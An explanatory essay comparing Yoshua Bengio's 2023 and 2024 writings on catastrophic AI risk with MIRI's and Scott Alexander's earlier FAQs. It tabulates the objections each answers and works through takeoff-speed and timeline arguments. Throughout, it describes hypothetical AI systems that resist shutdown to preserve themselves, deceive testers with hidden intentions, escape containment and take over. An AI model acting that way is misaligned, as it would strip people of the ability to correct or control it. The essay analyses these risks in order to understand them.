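# Yoshua Bengio's FAQs on catastrophic AI risk compared with earlier AI safety FAQs

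## What are these texts, and who wrote them?

Yoshua Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist best known for his work on deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks that underlies most current AI systems. In June 2023 and July 2024 he published two long texts on his website answering objections to the view that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, at worst human extinction. People working on AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, had written similar question-and-answer introductions since about 2011. Luke Muehlhauser wrote the *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and the blogger Scott Alexander published the *Superintelligence FAQ* in 2016. Both explain why an AI far more capable than any human might be dangerous, and both answer some of the objections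 Bengio later addressed.

### The Intelligence Explosion FAQ

Muehlhauser's text is the oldest of the four. According to a note on the page, its contents are current to 2013, it was last changed on 10 November 2015, and MIRI and Muehlhauser may no longer hold the views in it. But the text began earlier, under another title. In *Singularity FAQ*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, Muehlhauser announced that he had written a new FAQ for the website of the Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI.

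The references suggest that the first version dates from 2011. Muehlhauser cites a newspaper report of 17 February 2011 on the victory of IBM's Watson computer in the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and nothing from any later year. He also lists as "forthcoming" an expert survey that a journal printed in 2011. He was new to the institute at the time. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, which he posted as lukeprog on 10 December 2011, he says he started there as an intern and then became a researcher before he took over as director. The Computer History Museum's *Luke Muehlhauser*, a short biography from his time as director, lists a Singularity FAQ among his works.

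Readers on LessWrong went through the first version almost line by line, and some of the edits they prompted are still there. One objected to the statement that an AI designed to minimise suffering "would" kill all humans, so Muehlhauser changed the word to "might". Another thought many people would not see how a computer copy of a brain could run a million times faster than the original, so he added a parenthesis on how much faster circuits communicate than neurons. A third complained that he had defined "singularity" in one sense and then listed forecasts of different events under it, and he fixed that.

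MIRI's version replaces the term "singularity" with "intelligence explosion." The newer term comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines could design a still better one, and that repeating this process would leave human intelligence far behind. MIRI's version keeps the examples from 2011: Watson, the chess computer Deep Blue, and a robot named Adam that tested its own hypotheses about yeast. It presents neural networks, the technology on which Bengio built his career, as one of several possible routes to general AI.

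### The Superintelligence FAQ

Alexander says at the outset that his explanations are "loosely adapted" from *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Alexander divides the subject into three questions: why superintelligence is a concern, what a sudden jump to it from human-level AI would change, and what people could do to make the result safe. He wrote for readers new to the topic. After defining superintelligence, he first reassures them that serious people discuss it, and he names Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates, Elon Musk and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell.

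Alexander takes his examples from the AI of the time. He returns several times to the match in March 2016 in which AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. He could also still write that no AI in the world would pass a first-grade test of reading comprehension. An editor has since added a note at the top calling the text several years out of date but still a "solid layman's introduction". The note mentions OpenAI's GPT-4, so it dates from 2023 or later, the period in which Bengio was writing. A second note, beside the passage on reading tests, reports that GPT-4 scored better than 89 per cent of humans on the SAT, the law school admission test and the bar exam. Both notes correct the description of the technology without changing Alexander's argument.

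### Bengio's three texts

Muehlhauser worked for an organisation devoted to the danger he described and Alexander wrote as an interested outsider, whereas Bengio came from the field that was building the systems. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. He had thought the danger remote for years before he turned publicly to the subject in 2023, and people on both sides of the debate noticed his background when he did. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #8* introduced him as a renowned AI scientist. One commenter on the LessWrong page *Yoshua Bengio: How Rogue AIs may Arise* found it useful that the case came from "an AI person instead of an AI safety person". That is a single reader's remark, but Bengio's texts do differ from their predecessors more in who wrote them than in what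 they argue.

On 22 May 2023 Bengio published *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, which laid the groundwork for the FAQ a month later. He structured it almost like a proof, starting from two hypotheses. The first is that machines can have human-level intelligence, because brains are biological machines. The second is that a computer able to learn as well as a human would generally surpass humans, because computers can copy themselves, pool what the copies have learned and read far more than any person. From these he concludes that people could build a superintelligent AI with goals of its own. If those goals did not strictly include the well-being of humanity and the biosphere, Bengio calls the AI potentially rogue, meaning an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans. He follows his main claims with counter-arguments and rebuttals. For instance,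 he answers the objection that a rogue AI might be possible and yet never exist by describing people who would build one on purpose and others who would do so without seeing the consequences.

In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (the 2023 FAQ), Bengio explains that he had been hearing many arguments and wanted to clarify them, first for himself, because "I would really like to be convinced that we need not worry". He arranged 22 questions under six headings, from "Superdangerous AI" to "Desperation, hope and moral duty", and added a twenty-third in a postscript after hearing more objections. He put a poll for "AI and policy experts" before the questions, on the probability of four events that could lead to disaster, and at the end he asks readers to take it again to see whether their estimates have changed.

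Bengio published *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* a year later, in 2024. In the meantime he had taken part in debates, many of them with LeCun, a friend who disagrees with him on much of this, and had published a paper on how several countries might jointly govern the laboratories that build human-level AI. He had also spent seven months chairing the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, a survey of the evidence. More than 70 experts took part, and 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations supplied a panel. Throughout the essay he cites this survey, which gave him evidence he had lacked in 2023, and he acknowledges that it also records disagreement among the experts.

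### Who asks the questions

Most of the questions in Muehlhauser's FAQ are requests for information, such as what superintelligence is, what whole brain emulation is, or when an intelligence explosion might happen. Doubts are phrased as a newcomer's suggestions, such as keeping the machine in a box with no internet connection. Muehlhauser expected people to follow a link to a single answer, and told one critic that "not everybody will read the whole FAQ from start to finish". The answers are therefore short, repeat each other in places and end with lists of further reading. When he later posted part of a planned successor, as *FAI FAQ draft: what is the singularity*, one reader said he should state the opposing arguments and answer them. Another replied that an FAQ is meant to explain and define, and that counterarguments don't belong in it.

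Alexander writes his FAQ as a conversation with a sceptical, curious newcomer who has no position to defend. Many of the questions follow up on the previous answer, so they have nested numbers, down to 2.1.2.1. For example, when Alexander says that a superintelligence might dominate people as people dominate lions, the questioner points out that one unarmed human among lions would not last long. Alexander then explains why a single AI inside a technological civilisation would be better placed.

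Bengio says that he wrote the questions in his 2023 FAQ from the angle of someone who believes there is no need to worry, and the answers from the angle of someone who is concerned. The doubter talks like a colleague, brings up open problems in hierarchical reinforcement learning, and shares Bengio's attachment to open science. Some of the questions are full arguments several sentences long. Bengio often begins his answers by conceding something. When the doubter objects that nobody can make safety rules for a machine that does not yet exist, he answers, "I used to think exactly like this". One weakness of the format is that Bengio wrote both parts, so the doubter moves on to the next question where a real opponent could have pressed the point.

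In the 2024 essay he dropped the dialogue. Each of its thirteen sections has a heading that begins "For those", describes a group's reasoning, and explains why it has not convinced him. Some groups deny the danger, such as people who think human-level AI is impossible. Others may accept it but worry about something else, such as China winning a race or the neglect of harms that AI already does. Bengio argues that because the stakes are so high, anyone who concludes that there is nothing to worry about should have very strong evidence, and he finds that most of the arguments he has heard fall far short. A reader who rejects that standard will find many of the thirteen replies weaker than Bengio does.

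### The basic terms

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means an AI about as good as a human expert at nearly any cognitive task. Bengio leaves out tasks that require physical action.

*Superintelligence*, or ASI, means an AI much more capable than any human at nearly all such tasks. Muehlhauser took his working definition from a 1998 paper by Bostrom, who included social skills among the abilities, and Alexander's definition is close to it. In the 2023 FAQ, Bengio mostly uses a looser word, "superhuman", for an AI that outperforms people on a vast array of tasks. He calls such an AI "superdangerous" if it would seriously threaten humanity once it had goals whose pursuit could be catastrophic. The skills he has in mind include strategy, persuasion, inventing technology and hacking. The choice of words matters for the argument because an AI could have those skills and still be worse than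 a person at other tasks, such as folding laundry.

*Alignment* is the task of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend. As an example of failure, Bengio describes an AI that is asked to fix climate change and designs a virus to reduce the human population, because its instructions didn't make clear what counted as harm. Muehlhauser uses an older term, "Friendly AI", for an AI that has a good effect on humanity. An AI can be aligned without being Friendly, for example if it does what a murderous owner intends.

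*Instrumental goals* are subgoals that help with almost any final goal. Whatever its task, an AI will do better if it has more resources and nobody switches it off. Muehlhauser lists self-improvement, rational decision-making, keeping one's original goals, acquiring resources and self-protection.

Bengio describes two routes to catastrophe, *misuse* and *loss of control*. In misuse, people direct an AI to do harm. In loss of control, an AI pursues goals that nobody intended and people can no longer stop it. Both can happen at once, as when someone deliberately gives a powerful AI the goal of preserving itself and then cannot remove that goal.

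### What counts as borrowing

Many of Bengio's replies resemble older ones, but showing that he borrowed a reply requires a link, a name or an acknowledgement in his own text. There is such evidence for his answer to the suggestion that people could simply unplug a dangerous AI. He refers the reader to an overview by Oliver Sourbut, goes through the factors Sourbut uses to group the difficulties, and thanks Sourbut at the end of the FAQ. The thanks alone would be weaker evidence, because Bengio lists 22 people who commented on his draft, among them Russell and the AI safety researchers Andrew Critch and Dan Hendrycks, without saying which of them affected which answer.

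Similarities between Bengio's FAQs and earlier ones show only that an argument was already in print. In 2024, Bengio answered the objection that machines will never be conscious by saying that what an AI can do is what matters. Muehlhauser had given much the same answer more than a decade earlier, but Bengio does not name him there, and a researcher could easily reach the point alone. The two might also have a common source. Muehlhauser took his account of instrumental goals from a 2008 paper by Stephen Omohundro, Alexander adapted Bostrom, and by 2023 anyone who read about AI safety would have met these ideas in many places.

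## Which objections does each text answer?

Muehlhauser's FAQ has 22 questions, Alexander's has 23, and Bengio's 2023 FAQ has 23, counting the postscript. Bengio's 2024 essay has 13 headings. These totals are a poor measure of how many objections each author addressed, since many of the older questions are only requests for information. The table below compares how the four texts treat 14 objections.

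A number on its own marks where the author states the objection and replies to it. "In passing" means he mentions the subject while discussing something else. The headings of the 2024 essay are unnumbered, so the numbers in the table give their order from the top.

| Objection | MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* | Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* | Bengio's 2023 FAQ | Bengio's 2024 essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
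| It is impossible or far off | 2.8, 2.9 | 2 to 2.2 | Q1, Q2, Q3 | 1 (impossible), 2 (decades away), 3 (AGI but not ASI) |
| It has no consciousness or "true" intelligence | 2.9 | absent | in passing, Q1 | 1 |
| It would understand us | in passing, 4.1, 4.2 | 4.1 | Q8 | 4 (AI will be kind) |
| Give it rules or a good objective | 4.4, 4.5, 4.6 | 5.3, 5.4, 5.5 | Q9, Q10 | in passing, 5 |
| Box it | 4.3 | 3.2 | Q11, Q23 | absent |
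| Test it first | in passing, 3.3 | 5.2 | in passing, Q3, Q7 | in passing, 5, 10 |
| Switch it off | in passing, 4.2 | 5.1 | Q15 | in passing, 3, 4 |
| People would not misuse it | absent | in passing, 5.5 | Q5, Q14 | in passing, 4, 11 |
| Companies and existing law suffice | in passing, 3.3 | absent | in passing, Q5, Q8, Q9 | 5 (companies and law) |
| Open source protects us | absent | absent | Q7, Q19, Q20 | 11 (open source) |
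| Rival states would race ahead, and treaties would fail | in passing, 3.3 | in passing, 4 | Q20, Q21 | 8 (US and China), 9 (treaties) |
| The topic distracts from present harms | absent | absent | Q16 | 7 (short-term harms) |
| It is hype | absent | in passing, 1.1 | Q22 | absent |
| The probability is too small or unknown | absent | in passing, 6 | Q17, Q18 | 12 (Pascal's wager), 13 (no reliable numbers) |

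### Doubts about machines and doubts about people

Only one of the fourteen objections, that dangerous AI is impossible or far off, gets a direct reply in all four texts. The first seven objections, down to "Switch it off", concern what machines could do and how engineers might restrain them. Muehlhauser replies directly to four of these and Alexander to six. Bengio replies to five in 2023 and three in 2024. The other seven are mostly about who would use an AI, who would regulate it, and whether anyone should listen to the warnings. Muehlhauser and Alexander reply directly to none of these, while Bengio replies to six in 2023 and five in 2024.

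Bengio's own headings show the same shift. The largest group in the 2023 FAQ, "AI Alignment", has eight questions, though three are about keeping the AI offline, unplugging it, or deciding not to build it. In 2024, four headings are about whether very capable AI will come and whether it would be kind to us. Seven are about politics and economics, from company profits to rivalry between China and the United States, and the last two are about probability.

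The objections differ partly because the texts were written at different times. When Muehlhauser wrote, no company was selling a general-purpose chatbot, so nobody could argue about whether to publish the code of one. But Alexander and Bengio also answer different skeptics. The skeptic in Alexander's FAQ already accepts that a superintelligence would be dangerous in the hands of terrorists or an enemy government, but says that the problem would then be the government, "not the AI per se". Alexander therefore concentrates on showing that the AI itself could be the danger. He returns to misuse only near the end, where he imagines a perfectly obedient AI whose owner, the chief executive of Google, orders it to take over the world.

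Bengio counts misuse as one of his two routes to catastrophe, so he has to defend the claim that people might use AI to do great harm, which Alexander's doubter accepts without argument. He also has to answer people who think that good AIs would outnumber bad ones, that the law would stop the culprits, or that a rival country would do it anyway. Most of the entries in the lower half of his columns follow from his decision to include misuse.

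The table also favors Bengio over Muehlhauser. It covers 19 of Bengio's 23 questions from 2023 and 11 of his 13 headings from 2024, compared with 13 of Alexander's questions and only 6 of Muehlhauser's. An "absent" in the MIRI column often means that Muehlhauser was explaining something rather than answering an objection. The four questions from 2023 without a row are Q4, on why AI should be worse than the dangerous technologies people have already survived; Q6, on its benefits; Q12, on whether machines can form subgoals; and Q13, on why they would have a survival instinct when people could build them as tools. The table also leaves out the 2024 sections for those who want to speed up AI research and for those who think it is too late to regulate.

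### What Bengio left out

Muehlhauser devotes one question to whole brain emulation, which means copying all the cells and connections of a human brain into a computer. It mattered to him because it could produce machine intelligence even if nobody worked out the principles of thought. MIRI's page says that an emulation running at a million times normal speed could do more thinking in one second than a person does in 31 years. This is a mistake, since a million seconds is about eleven and a half days, and 31 years would require a speed-up of about a billion times. Muehlhauser adds that people could copy such an emulation and set millions of copies to work on separate problems. He also includes questions on genetic enhancement of intelligence and on connecting brains to computers.

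Bengio mentions none of these routes. In 2023 he saw a "significant non-zero probability" that the recipe for superhuman AI would build on what researchers had already discovered, and that chance was enough for his argument without a second route. He did keep the argument that AI can be copied. In 2024 he wrote that a single trained AI as good as the best AI researchers could run as hundreds of thousands of copies without rest. Muehlhauser expected much the same of emulated brains.

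A second omission concerns the choice of values. Muehlhauser describes a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, called Coherent Extrapolated Volition. An early AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and a superintelligence would then pursue the wishes on which people converge. Yudkowsky proposed this because human values are complicated and they change. Leaving out even a minor value, such as the love of novelty, could spoil the future. A superintelligence with the best morals of ancient Greece would have locked in a horrifying world, and our own morals may look no better to later generations. Muehlhauser notes the doubt that humanity's wishes would converge at all.

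Alexander has a milder version, an AI that understands human morality and agrees with it, and he admits that philosophers have not managed to spell that morality out. Bengio mentions the same difficulty, saying that people disagree about values and don't know how to formalise them, but he offers no procedure for extrapolating them. He asks for a large and diverse group of people to decide which systems should exist and how to program them. This leaves the choice of values to institutions, which suits a text about regulation, but it doesn't solve the Greek problem, because a representative body in 2023 would still have the morals of 2023.

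The third objection missing from Bengio's texts is that people could test a weaker AI before it becomes superintelligent. Alexander gives this objection its own question and answers that they could, but that it might not work. Muehlhauser raises the same worry in one sentence of his answer on dangers. Bengio instead presents testing as one of the remedies. He recommends capability evaluations and audits in 2023, and in 2024 he suggests that regulators could rely on non-profit organisations competing to design better ones. Alexander's doubt also applies to those recommendations. Bengio comes closest to it in 2024, when he says that the complexity of a trained system makes it hard to rule out hidden intentions and deception.

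### What the 2024 essay no longer gives a heading

In 2023 Bengio answered the proposals to keep an AI off the network (Q11) and to unplug it (Q15). In the postscript he added a question about how a program without a body could threaten anyone, evidently because readers kept asking. His FAQ from a year later has no heading for either proposal, and it doesn't mention keeping an AI off the network at all. The charge of hype no longer has a heading either.

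Bengio doesn't explain these omissions. In 2024 he still doesn't think people could easily switch off a dangerous AI, since he argues that one with a goal of preserving itself would resist, and might get rid of humans to make sure they never tried. But his reply to "just unplug it" appears only in the earlier text. He was probably addressing a different audience by 2024. Several of the new headings are objections that an official, an economist or a fellow researcher would raise, such as that companies have every reason to build safe products, that the argument is a version of Pascal's wager, or that machines may equal us and then stop improving. The skeptic in the 2023 text mentions countries that cheat on treaties without naming any, while a 2024 heading names the United States and China.

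### What MIRI and Alexander answered elsewhere

MIRI and Alexander both published replies elsewhere, so judging them by one FAQ each would be unfair. Rob Bensinger wrote a second FAQ for MIRI, with seven questions about its own work, and last updated it in September 2016. It handles timing better than Muehlhauser's FAQ does. Bensinger lists reasons to begin safety research even if smarter-than-human AI is 50 or 100 years away, including that starting too late risks more than starting too early. He quotes Russell saying that the main concern is a machine's ability to make high-quality decisions, not "spooky emergent consciousness". He also gives two reasons why testing may be inadequate: a system that behaves well in tests may behave differently afterwards, and a superintelligence might notice flaws in a test environment that its builders missed.

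Bensinger is careful about forecasts too. He reports an early 2013 survey of the hundred most cited living authors in AI, of whom 29 replied. Their median estimates for a machine that could do most human professions as well as a typical person were a 10 per cent chance by 2023, 50 per cent by 2048 and 90 per cent by 2080. Most MIRI researchers roughly accepted the first two dates but thought AI could arrive well after 2080. The survey is weak evidence of what the field believed because so few people replied, but MIRI's view of it shows less certainty about dates than its critics might have expected.

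MIRI's 2017 *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* is the more important text for this comparison. Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, had given a talk against worrying about superintelligence, and MIRI sorted his points into eleven "inside-view" and eleven "outside-view" criticisms. An inside-view criticism disputes a step in the argument for worrying. For instance, Cegłowski argued that a bodiless AI might be as helpless with people as Stephen Hawking was with cats, which he could not make obey him despite being far cleverer. MIRI answered that an internet connection is enough to trade shares, rent computers or hire someone to put the cat in its carrier.

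An outside-view criticism compares a belief, or the people who hold it, to others that turned out badly, without disputing the steps of the argument. Cegłowski compared concern about superintelligence to a religion and thought it encouraged megalomania. MIRI replied that such criticisms are too easy to make against people who are right. If the crop scientist Norman Borlaug had predicted that he would save a billion lives, his listeners could have dismissed him as grandiose. Similarly, MIRI wrote, anyone who bet against the Wright brothers because so many people before them had wrongly thought they could fly would lose money. In Bengio's 2023 FAQ, it is the doubter who cites the Wright brothers, asking whether anyone could have written rules for airplane safety before them.

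This reply fills several gaps in the MIRI column. It opens with the objection that long-term dangers distract from near-term misuse of AI, which Bengio took up six years later in Q16. MIRI answers that attention to one danger probably brings attention to related ones. Cegłowski gives the example of a brilliant roommate who only played video games. MIRI replies that designers might be able to give AI limited ambitions too, but warns that companies may not do so if extra safety reduces their profits or puts them behind competitors. Bengio made a similar point about companies in 2024. Rival states appear only in a footnote, which quotes Stanisław Lem's 1959 novel *The Investigation* on two powers building ever larger strategy machines. The reply doesn't mention open source.

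MIRI ends by naming five propositions and says that giving up any of them would make it much more sympathetic to Cegłowski:

- A machine's values are independent of its abilities, so it can grow in power without growing kinder.
- Other things being equal, more computing ability brings more power.
- Computing ability helps a machine improve itself, in a loop that could double its ability in something closer to weeks than years.
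- There are strong economic incentives to build autonomous agents that pursue an assigned objective as far as they can.
- Human empathy and restraint depend partly on special features of our brains, so a general problem-solver would be easier to build without them.

Four of the five are about machines, and the other, on economic incentives, is about why people would build dangerous ones. A reader who rejected the first or the last would have a strong reason not to fear loss of control. That reader could still fear misuse, since a malicious owner might supply the goal, and so would need Bengio's replies about access and regulation.

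Alexander too had written about some of the subjects missing from his FAQ. He discussed open AI in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) and collected researchers' opinions in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, both on his blog, Slate Star Codex.

### Objections outside the table

A wiki page, *List of arguments against working on AI safety*, provides a check on the table's choice of rows, because its author was not summarising any of these FAQs. Several of the table's rows, including boxing the machine, fall under just one of the page's thirteen arguments, that AI will be safe by default, so the table's fourteen rows are only one way of dividing the subject. The page rates nearly all of the arguments as weak, except for opportunity cost, the possibility that some other problem deserves the effort more. None of the four texts has a question on opportunity cost. The list also includes the argument that enough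 people are already working on AI safety. No question or heading in the four texts raises it, but Alexander answers it in effect in his last part, where he says the field has only a few dozen researchers and a few million dollars and needs to grow. Bengio writes in 2024 that investment in safety is still not sufficient.

Both arguments are reasons for a person to spend time or money elsewhere. They would matter to the donors and prospective researchers MIRI hoped to attract, but Muehlhauser only names the few groups and people working on the problem. They matter less to Bengio, who mostly wants governments to act and says in 2024 that there are enough resources to work on capabilities and safety at the same time. The list has no entry for open source or the charge of hype.

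A reader pointed out another gap in a comment below the *Superintelligence FAQ*, asking whether someone could add a seventh part to Alexander's six: "Why do very smart people in high places say this is not a problem?" Alexander named eminent people who were worried. He also quoted and rebutted the computer scientist Andrew Ng's comparison of the subject to overpopulation on Mars, but he did not ask why an expert like Ng would make it.

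Bengio's 2024 essay, which sorts doubters into groups, is the closest of the four to that seventh part, though he says less about why able people find the doubters' reasoning persuasive. He attributes many calls to speed up AI to rich individuals and technology lobbies with money at stake, and leaves the psychology of developers to a later post. MIRI has since published a question-and-answer page for each chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *Resources for Chapter 12* covers the behaviour and claims of AI laboratories, about which Muehlhauser had no questions.

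## How do they answer the claim that dangerous AI is impossible or far off?

People who see no reason to worry yet may believe that machines can never match human intelligence, that they could but only after many decades, or that AI will stop improving once it reaches human level. Muehlhauser mainly answers the claim that human-level AI is impossible, and Alexander mainly answers the claim that it is far off. Bengio answers both claims in 2023, and in 2024 he gives each of the three beliefs its own heading.

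### The intelligence explosion and its dates

Muehlhauser starts by noting that computers have overtaken people at one task after another. His earliest example is a 1956 program that found a more elegant proof of one theorem than Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead's in *Principia Mathematica*. Computers were still far short of human intelligence when he wrote, but AI designers had more and more hardware, data, neuroscience and theory to work with. He argues that people may therefore one day build a machine better than themselves at designing AI, which would set off the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good described. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

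This gives an order of events but no dates. In a book chapter from the same period, Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) likewise wrote only that humans may create human-level AI this century and that an intelligence explosion may follow soon after. For dates, the FAQ lists eleven predictions by other people. The earliest is from the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected human-level machines by 2030. Yudkowsky expected the intelligence explosion by 2060. The roboticist Rodney Brooks and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter thought it would probably not come this century, and the quantum computing expert Michael Nielsen put the probability by 2100 between 0.2 and about 70 per cent.

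Polls disagreed just as widely. People at a 2009 conference on AGI gave a median date of 2045 for an even chance of superintelligence, assuming massive new funding. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI, 41 per cent of participants said machines would never reach the human level. Muehlhauser warns that the 2009 attendees were already inclined to think AGI was near. Such conflicting predictions could not establish a date, but they did show that a sceptic in 2013 had no expert consensus to appeal to.

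### Whether a dangerous machine needs a mind

According to Muehlhauser, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that no computational machine can reproduce human cognitive abilities. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block argued that certain kinds of machine cannot have a mind, meaning consciousness and thoughts that are about something. Muehlhauser replies to Searle and Block that an intelligence explosion requires only a machine that solves problems better than humans in a wide variety of unpredictable environments. He quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who said that asking whether machines can think is no more interesting than asking whether submarines can swim.

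That reply works even if Searle and Block are right, because a machine with no inner life could still design a better machine. Muehlhauser's answer to Dreyfus and Penrose is weaker. He says the AI need not be a "classical computational system", which avoids their argument but relies on a kind of machine he doesn't describe.

In 2024 Bengio repeats his reply about consciousness and extends it to two newer objections, that AI systems "just predict the next word" and that they lack "true" intelligence. If "true" means "the way humans are intelligent", he agrees that they lack it. But he argues that the risk depends on what a system can do and what goals it has, and that people already build systems with goals. Against the impossibility claim, the 2023 FAQ repeats his earlier premise that brains are biological machines and adds that nobody has evidence of an inherent barrier to building machines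 at least as intelligent as humans. Strictly, this shows only that some physical object can be intelligent, and a follower of Penrose could reply that a brain does something no computer program can. In 2024 Bengio supports his argument with a chart of test results from 2000 to 2024 that shows computers passing the human level in reading, image recognition and other skills. Muehlhauser had a handful of examples, mostly from narrow fields such as chess.

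### Alexander's three takeoff speeds

The questioner in the *Superintelligence FAQ* thinks it is early to worry about machines that aren't as smart as rats. Alexander answers "Maybe". He mentions a survey in which leading AI scientists on average expected human-level AI as early as 2040, but he mostly discusses how long it would take to get from human-level AI to superintelligence.

He invents a scale on which a rat scores 10, a chimpanzee 30, an average human 100 and Einstein 200. In a slow takeoff, computers gain two points a year. They would take fifty years to get from the average human to Einstein, and in that time people could work with them as equals, test them and build institutions. In a moderate takeoff, AI goes from less intelligent than a smart adult in late 2065 to far smarter than Einstein in 2066. A fast takeoff takes days or weeks.

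Alexander uses evolution to argue for the moderate speed. It took about fifty million years to get from the first rat-like creatures to chimpanzees, about five million to get from chimpanzees to humans, and no evolution to get from the average human to Einstein. He redraws the scale with the average human at 98 and Einstein at 100, so that a computer goes from one to the other in a single year. He also points to Go, where in six months programs went from never having won a fair game against a professional to beating Lee Sedol. The Go example is better evidence because it is about machines, and the time natural selection took to make a change is a weak guide to how hard engineers will find it.

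He begins the case for the fast speed with hardware. AlphaGo ran at about 0.5 petaflops, a measure of calculations per second, while the fastest supercomputer of 2016, China's TaihuLight, ran at almost 100. Suppose an AI on AlphaGo's hardware matched Einstein and made one revolutionary discovery every five years. On a machine two hundred times faster, it would make about forty a year, or one every nine days. Now suppose it works on AI and each discovery makes it 10% faster.

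### The 90-day example

If each interval is a tenth shorter than the one before, the intervals are 9 days, 8.1 days, 7.29 days and so on. The number of breakthroughs has no limit, but their total duration does:

9 + 8.1 + 7.29 + … = 9 / (1 − 0.9) = 90 days

After *n* breakthroughs, 90 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) days have passed.

| Breakthrough | Time since the previous one | Day on which it comes |
|---|---|---|
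| 1st | 9 days | 9 |
| 7th | 4.8 days | 47 |
| 22nd | just under 1 day | 81 |
| 130th | just under 1 second | the last seconds of day 90 |

Alexander starts the process on January 1 and has it producing a breakthrough every second late on March 29, a day or two earlier than the formula gives. His dates fit intervals that shrink by a tenth, though he describes a "10% speed improvement", which taken literally would divide each interval by 1.1 and stretch the total to 99 days. The process is also faster than exponential, though he calls it exponential. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, but here the speed doubles in the first 45 days, again in the next 22 or so, and again in about 11.

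The argument depends on three assumptions that Alexander mostly leaves unstated. The first is that the AI begins as an Einstein of AI research. The second is that breakthroughs don't get harder. If each one took 11 per cent more thinking than the last, the extra work would cancel the gain in speed, and the AI would keep making one every nine days. The third is that only thinking takes time. If every breakthrough also needed a one-day experiment that could not be shortened, breakthroughs would never come less than a day apart, and the first 130 would take about 220 days.

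Alexander asks whether he is extrapolating a trend too far, and replies that such trends have sometimes held even when they looked absurd. The world economy took a thousand years to double after AD 1 and now doubles in about ten, and people ridiculed the idea of ten billion transistors on a chip before it happened. He claims only that a fast takeoff is "one more possibility" to worry about.

He needs to show only that dangerous AI is possible, because his argument is about how little warning there might be. To rebut Andrew Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars, he imagines 100 colonists there who double in number every twenty years and decide to act once the planet is three-quarters full. He calculates that they would have ignored the problem for 458 years and have six left to solve it. The correct figures are about 523 years and eight years, but the colonists would still have left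 themselves little time.

### Bengio on the missing pieces

In his 2023 FAQ, Bengio agreed with skeptics that AI lacked fundamental pieces. He thought language models had acquired much of what psychologists call "system 1" thinking, which is fast and intuitive. They were still poor at the slow, deliberate thinking of "system 2", including reasoning, modelling the world and its causes, and judging their own uncertainty. But researchers were working on all of these with enormous funding, and Bengio thought existing proposals might bring radical improvement within a few years. His 95 per cent confidence interval for superhuman intelligence was 5 to 20 years, or mid-2028 to mid-2043, which was shorter than the one he had held before ChatGPT.

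The doubter then compares research to climbing a mountain and finding another one behind it. Muehlhauser had mentioned people who expect hidden obstacles but had not answered them. Bengio replies that there may or may not be another mountain, and that with so much money going into the research, prudence is wiser than confidence either way. He concedes a lot here, since he lets the doubter go on believing in the obstacle and asks only that nobody plan as if it were certain.

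Bengio answers the doubter's question about the Wright brothers by saying that a technology with over 100 million users is well past that stage. He adds that some rules don't depend on how a technology is designed. Governments can require licences, audits and reports for any dangerous technology, and a global regime regulates biological agents even though nobody knows which pathogen will turn up. In 2024 his main point is timing. Laws and treaties take years or decades to put in place, and nobody knows when AGI will come, so a government that waits for it will probably be late, which is the same mistake Alexander's Martians make.

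### Copies that share what they learn

Bengio credits Geoffrey Hinton with the argument that computers can pool what their copies have learned, and links to a recording of Hinton making it. People share knowledge through language at a few bits per second, while computers running copies of one neural network can exchange trillions of parameters, the numbers that store what the network has learned. A year later, Bengio credits Hinton again when he answers people who think AI will stop at the human level.

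The 2024 essay then makes an argument close to Good's. The hundreds of thousands of copies of an AI researcher that Bengio describes would build better AI, which would do better research, and the world might go from AGI to superintelligence in "a matter of months". Bengio imagines many copies working at once, rather than Alexander's single mind thinking faster and faster, and he can point to a precedent, since one trained GPT-4 already served millions of people at once. But the copies would have to share a limited number of chips to run and to do experiments, and he doesn't discuss how much that would slow them.

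Bengio also says the missing breakthrough might combine GPT-4's knowledge and command of language with AlphaGo's ability to plan. Alexander had used AlphaGo in 2016 as an example of how suddenly machines can improve, while Bengio in 2024 treated it as one of two existing parts that nobody had yet combined.

### The length of tasks AI can complete

The most widely cited measure of AI progress since these texts appeared comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. METR records how long people take to complete a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and defines a model's time horizon as the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) reports that METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, and that a later revision found much faster growth. Between those two estimates, Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates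 from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025, and noted that progress had come without very large jumps. By November 2026 the usual figure was four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

These multiples are easy to misread. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take them two minutes. A model's time horizon therefore rises from 3 minutes to 30 minutes much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

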